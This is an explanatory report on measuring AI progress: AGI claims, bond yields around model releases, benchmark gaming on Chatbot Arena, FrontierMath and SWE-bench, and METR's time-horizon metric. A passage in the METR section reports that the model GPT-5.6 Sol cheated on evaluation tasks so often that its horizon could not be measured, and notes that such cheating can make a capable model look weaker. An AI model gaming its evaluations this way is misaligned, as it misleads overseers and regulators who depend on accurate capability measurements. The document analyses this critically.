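On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

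Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe him. That incentive doesn't make his claim false, but nobody could check it without a definition of AGI.

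In the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as finding Astra itself "pretty impressive" and feeling vindicated by its use of symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long advocated. Forrester criticises Marcus for helping to write one definition of AGI, the ten-ability score, and then arguing from a more demanding list. Marcus may well have been inconsistent, but his objection to Huang doesn't depend on which definition he prefers.

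The talk of AGI doesn't seem to have affected any safety decision at OpenAI. The company had slowed Astra's release because of a separate finding about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### What new models do to markets

Investors might respond to a new model by buying shares in AI companies, and they might also change their expectations for the whole economy. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for signs of changed economic expectations in US government bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so yields fall when prices rise. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

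The economists measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, then repeated the measurement with 30 days on each side. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end, a fall of that size raises the price by about 1%.

To see whether chance could explain this, they drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. For bonds of ten to twenty years, the random dates very rarely produced changes as large as the real ones in the 15-day window. The p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, were below 0.01. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.039 for the shorter window and 0.132 for the longer one. The evidence that yields moved around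 releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus about when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. They did not change significantly around the second group.

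The falls in interest rates are surprising because investors who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which should push rates up. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, since there is little point in saving for a future one won't see. In the study's simplest model, the falls would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither seems a natural response to news of faster AI progress.

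Other explanations fit better. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds. Faster growth would also help the government pay its debts. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. At that ratio, only about 0.014 points of extra productivity growth would lower yields by 0.1 points. Bond investors could therefore be responding to a modest economic benefit without believing that AI will transform the economy.

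The study has other limits. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. Dropping any single date changes the result little, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. The effect may also depend on the type of model. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

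Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares responded clearly to the average release, even when Metaculus forecasts moved to earlier dates. This suggests that impressive launches don't reliably lift AI stocks. It doesn't settle whether a launch helps the developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period and investors valued them in occasional funding rounds.

Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends almost nine months before Astra, so it provides no estimate for that release. Much of the immediate reaction was opinion. Fortune (2026) reports that the television commentator Jim Cramer said Nvidia was benefiting from the release, and that a cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee".

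Even a sharp move in Nvidia's price would be hard to interpret. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced model updates in the same week, and US markets were closed on the Monday after Huang's post, so traders on Tuesday were reacting to a long weekend of news. October's fall in technology shares also began during the six weeks after Astra's launch.

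## Working to the score: Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and SWE-bench

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two scores was about how to test a finished model. Developers can also influence a score earlier, by testing many versions and publishing the best result, by paying for the test and seeing its questions, or by training on answers already online. Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and SWE-bench have each raised at least one of these concerns. FrontierMath and SWE-bench also contained many faulty questions.

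### Voting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on how these votes ranked the models.

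A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best predict the votes:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, ignoring ties, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The ratings reflect which answers visitors liked, which aren't always the correct ones.

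### Publishing the best of several versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests among 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unnamed versions of a model at once and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google 10, while academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

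To see how this inflates a score, suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. If each copy receives about 1,200 votes, luck typically moves its measured rating by about 10 points up or down.

| Copies tested | Average rating of the best copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

The copies are equally good, so the extra 20 points come entirely from luck. A rival that entered an equally good model only once would, on average, appear 20 points behind.

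Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena itself with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes only its best result takes advantage of that noise.

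The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 versions raised it by about 50. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume between versions, and estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for those numbers, so Arena's estimate seems reasonable for identical copies. But the simulated versions differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead reflected a real difference.

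New votes also reduce the effect of luck. If the highest-scoring of the 27 copies received 2,000 more votes and Arena pooled them with the first 1,200, its average advantage would fall from 20 points to about 7 or 8. If Arena counted only the new votes, the advantage would disappear.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately, including Cohere, which had tested nine models. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had explained how it tested unreleased models. But Arena promised only after the criticism to say explicitly that developers could test several versions, and a small lab could easily have missed the opportunity before then.

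Private testing also lets developers collect the questions visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks.

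Arena replied that an AI judge scores the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Goodhart's law would still predict a model that improves mainly on questions resembling the test.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick. That put Maverick second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. The released model came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

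The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth when Arena adjusted for style, so presentation explains only part of its success. The fall to 32nd makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models had nearly the same score.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its rules (Willison, 2025). Meta denied training its models on test questions. Even if that is true, the advertised rating misled anyone who expected to download the model that had earned it. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit".

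### What Arena changed

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address the Llama 4 problem fairly directly. A developer that wants a public score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest it.

Developers may still test several versions privately and see the results. If they release one of these versions, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than Arena's original plan, which would have applied the label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied.

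Arena adopted neither of the two strongest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score and to limit how many versions each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would show how many attempts a developer had needed, but it might also discourage developers from testing unfinished models, and Arena considers the early feedback from those tests useful. A cap would avoid this problem but still allow some score inflation.

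Arena also has a financial reason to keep developers happy. LMArena (2026) says it earns revenue by evaluating models for AI labs and other businesses. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's run rate rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Arena decides how much private testing to allow, and the companies that benefit most from that testing also pay Arena. None of this shows that Arena changes ratings for its customers, and outsiders can check some of its work using the code and data it publishes.

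The conflict could matter more as Arena moves into safety. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Arena raised $200 million and released an Alignment Index to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. An inflated alignment score could help a developer justify releasing an unsafe model, which would be worse than a customer buying the wrong model because of an inflated chat rating.

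### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with answers a computer can check, that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

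OpenAI also had access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding earlier, and acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for openness. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which areas of mathematics its model needs to practise.

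Epoch AI responded by creating a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and by stating publicly what OpenAI could see. If a model scored 80% on the shared problems and 50% on equally hard held-out ones, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that access had helped. A smaller difference would be harder to interpret, because chance alone typically moves a score near 50% on 50 problems by about 7 percentage points.

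In July 2025 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 problems harder than the rest of the benchmark. The best model at launch solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, fourteen months after launching it.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and the new Tier 4 had only 43 problems. A wrong answer key can lower a model's score by rejecting a correct solution, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a model with 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound ones, which is still far below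 97.6%.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The model receives a program's code and a description of a fault reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and has to write a fix. Automated tests then check whether the program works. In 2024 OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had screened for fairness.

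On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit in which it concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a programmer might be asked to stop a program from crashing when it opens an empty file. If the test also required a function with a particular name, which the bug report never mentioned, it would reject a correct fix that used a different name.

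The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem but failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%. A score well above that might mean the model had guessed what the faulty tests required or had already seen the answers.

The problems and their solutions come from public websites. OpenAI found evidence that leading models had seen some of them in training, which is known as contamination.

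Contamination raises benchmark scores, while faulty tests lower them. If a regulator used a coding benchmark to decide when AI needed stricter safeguards, leaked answers would tend to make it act too early and faulty tests too late. The errors might partly cancel out, but the regulator couldn't rely on that.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another version, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Later in 2026 it audited Pro as well and withdrew that recommendation too.

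OpenAI competes with other developers on the tests it was judging, so it could benefit from discrediting one that made its rivals look good. But it had helped create the benchmark it was criticising, and other researchers could inspect the public problems. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, when it rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". A developer's audit is useful evidence when outsiders can check it, but a developer shouldn't have the final say on which tests count.

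### Who pays for hard questions?

More careful checking would have caught many of these errors, but it requires experts, who are expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the market will not pay for enough of this work. Their argument starts with how useful a test question is for comparing models:

usefulness = closeness to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

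A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can solve, because a question that all or none of them solve can't distinguish between them. A question's exposure runs from 0, if developers have never seen it and can't predict it, to 1, if it is no longer useful at all. As models improve, the easier questions become less useful, and only very skilled people can write replacements.

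Esposito and Zhang support the claim about scarce skills with pay data from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These workers earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that such experts are scarce, but it does not measure the shortage of good test questions.

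The claim that there are too few benchmarks rests on an economic argument. Suppose a new benchmark would cost $3 million to build and be worth a total of $10 million to researchers, customers and regulators. If its maker could collect only 20% of that value, it would take in $2 million, less than the benchmark cost, so it wouldn't build it. Esposito and Zhang assume that makers capture only part of the value but don't measure how much. The assumption is plausible because anyone can read a published score without paying.

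AI developers are the obvious candidates to fill the gap, since they have money and want hard tests. But they may then gain access to the questions, as OpenAI did, or influence which skills a test covers. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding and independent management, with the questions kept secret and the procedures made public. Outsiders could then learn who wrote a test, how they checked it for leaks and when they planned to retire it, without seeing questions that developers could train on.

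The drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check its questions for errors, as programmers could with SWE-bench's public tests. Anyone running a secret test would need to pay independent reviewers to check it.

### The case for working to a score

Trying to raise a score can be a good use of a developer's time if the test measures something people need. Meta claimed that its Llama 4 Maverick model could handle one million tokens of text, but in a test by the fiction site Fiction.live it answered only 28.1% of questions about 120,000-token stories correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly. To raise that score honestly, Meta would have had to fix a real weakness, one that Maverick's high Arena rating did not reveal.

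In a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said that even a benchmark that AI saturates on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. He also defended careful work on benchmarks, citing GPQA, a set of science questions checked by experts in several fields, which lasted about two years even though much better reasoning models appeared in that time. Burnham makes benchmarks for a living, so he has reason to be optimistic, but a two-year useful life is a success in this field.

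He suggested judging the cost of benchmarks against AI companies' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and a $5 million benchmark would cost less than 0.005% of that. The industry can afford better tests, but this doesn't answer Esposito and Zhang's concern, because a company may still prefer to let somebody else pay.

Keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly makes answers harder to memorise, but it does less to stop developers from learning what the judges like. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, yet a developer can still tune a model to write the long, heavily formatted answers that visitors seem to prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about models becoming too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

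Another approach is to use tasks that can be made harder as models improve. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using only the documentation and a working copy it can run. The developers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

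Epoch AI has also begun testing models on unsolved mathematics problems, in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them, and a model that solves one of these problems has done something useful even if its developer was working only for the score. But such problems are hard to find because they must interest mathematicians and have solutions that a computer can check.

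## METR's time horizon as a measure of progress

AI models eventually score near the maximum on most benchmarks. METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, instead measures progress in human working time, which has no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, and investors now study it as closely as researchers do.

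### From human hours to a horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 new shorter ones. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. It then excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so if three people succeeded in 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts the task as a 2-hour task.

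Each AI model then attempts each of the same tasks six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and staff review any attempt that looks like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

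Here t is the time people need to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

On the original tasks, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. At 80% success, (t ÷ h)^b must equal one quarter, so the two values give the slope:

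b = log 4 ÷ log(289 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.58

With this slope, the model's odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last row is only an extrapolation, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Which row matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. A programmer who can check the work in a minute may be happy with 50%, while a bank that lets AI move money unsupervised would want more than 99%.

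The chosen success rate also affects how fast progress looks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, had a 50% horizon more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with that horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

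### Horizons and doubling times

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and estimated many of the horizons again. The main series up to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, runs as follows:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
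| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR has published several doubling times for this series, and they lead to very different forecasts. The dates below show when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, if it grew at each rate from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes.

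| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

Extending the fastest of the three trends gives a horizon of about 14 hours at the end of March 2026, so Mythos Preview was on or above all three. But part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

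The first five values in the series also predate a correction. METR reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following a few results too closely. Fixing it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction hardly changes the long-run trend, but it shows how much the newest values depend on statistical choices.

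### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and the latter are now scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

METR's time horizon estimates have very wide margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

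GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, exposed another weakness. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World gives the three values:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
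| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The first and last values differ by about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

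Under METR's usual rule, a developer gains nothing from a model that cheats. But the rule can understate a model's ability, which is a problem for safety. A model that exploits a loophole might have been able to do the task honestly, so the more a capable model cheats, the weaker it looks. A regulator who tightened safeguards at a 24-hour horizon would not have tightened them for Sol under this rule.

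Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also reflect unequal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By his analysis, the rise in time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overstates how much the models improved.

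METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

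### What readers infer from the chart

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, published an essay declaring that AGI had arrived, citing METR's chart as evidence of how long AI agents could work. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours at 50% success. Calling that AGI assumes that success half the time is good enough and that results on software tasks carry over to most other work.

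METR rejects the second assumption. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with an eight-hour horizon in programming might have a five-minute horizon in another job.

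The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors search METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizon. It also repeats the claim, which it says may be slightly exaggerated, that the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article gives no evidence that a new time horizon result has moved share prices, and AI companies have many other reasons to buy chips, including demand they cannot yet meet.

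The AI Futures Project uses task length as one way to estimate when AGI will arrive. A researcher who had just joined METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions for software engineering in 2026 already looked much too conservative a month after she made them. By contrast, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, and that many readers had wrongly taken it as confirmation of AGI within five years.

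Some forecasters have also extended the series beyond what METR can measure. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of that index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate may be right, but it assumes that the old relationship still holds and isn't a new measurement of performance on long tasks.

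### From software tasks to valuable work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI model can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR has also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

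Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these problems, we can learn almost nothing about automation from the chart. He points out that few of the tasks involve other people or have consequences for mistakes, and complains that the human times come from a small, biased group of METR's peers. The complaint about human times matters most for the absolute values. If every tester took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would also distort the trend.

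Data from inside AI companies now allow a more direct check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR-style estimates based on capability scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

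Some of that gap was predictable. Naam says an expert who knows a project might finish one of the tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers did. That would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening because real-world horizons are growing slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's November update, reports success rates for two lengths of research task. Fitting METR's type of curve to them gives rough horizons:

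| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The real-work horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but the horizon at 80% barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain, since they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those in the data, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the table suggests that Naam's slow growth and the forecasters' fast growth can both be real, because OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks that they often fail without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

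Agents also did far better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which comes from outside the AI developers, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

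For the open-ended tasks in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR has separately studied how AI affects people's productivity. In its best-known study, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Time horizons were rising quickly at the time, so anyone who inferred a productivity gain from them would have been wrong about these developers.

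METR's latest productivity result is more favourable to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

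The pilot compares two AI models, so its result can't be compared directly with the earlier 19% slowdown, which came from comparing work with and without AI. Making a script run faster also has an obvious score. If such work filled half of a researcher's week and nothing else changed, the week's work would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

METR has also tried measuring AI in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An expenditure horizon is much closer than a time horizon to what an investor wants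 to know, but these results come from one contest, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

Customers need to trust a model's work, however cheap it is. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that Mythos Preview's record horizon won't by itself persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised. A company that has to check all of the AI's work may save little, especially if checking takes an expert nearly as long as doing the work.

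### METR's independence from developers

Investors' interest gives developers a reason to raise their models' time horizons, which they can do without cheating. Developers can train models intensively on coding because a program can check the answers, and most of METR's original tasks are of that kind. Training for judgment is harder, and until November it would have done little to raise a model's measured horizon. A developer trying to raise that number would therefore tend to widen the gap between what METR measured and what most jobs require.

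METR also revises its estimates, which investors may not expect of a financial reference. In January, it raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. It warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and chooses which to test. As of May 2026, the tracker listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An investor who saw no new record for three months might conclude that progress had stalled, even if METR had only lacked the staff to test newer models.

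METR is more financially independent than Arena, whose customers include the developers it ranks. Most of METR's money comes from private philanthropy, and it accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but no payments. METR also has personal ties to AI developers. At least one person who co-wrote the original study now works at Anthropic, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Neither tie shows that METR has favoured a developer, but a bank examiner with similar ties would probably have to disclose them.

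Developers have the most influence when METR needs something that isn't public. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without its usual safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that, in exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. The account still embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the approval was not a veto on bad news.

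Anthropic had similar power over METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

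The horizons of public models are easier to trust. METR publishes its data and analysis code, as Fithian's re-analysis shows, and a developer that stopped cooperating could not easily prevent METR from testing a model that anyone can buy. However, METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. The developer may know the result before release, but investors and regulators who rely on the chart find out afterwards, and they learn nothing about models that the developer keeps for itself.

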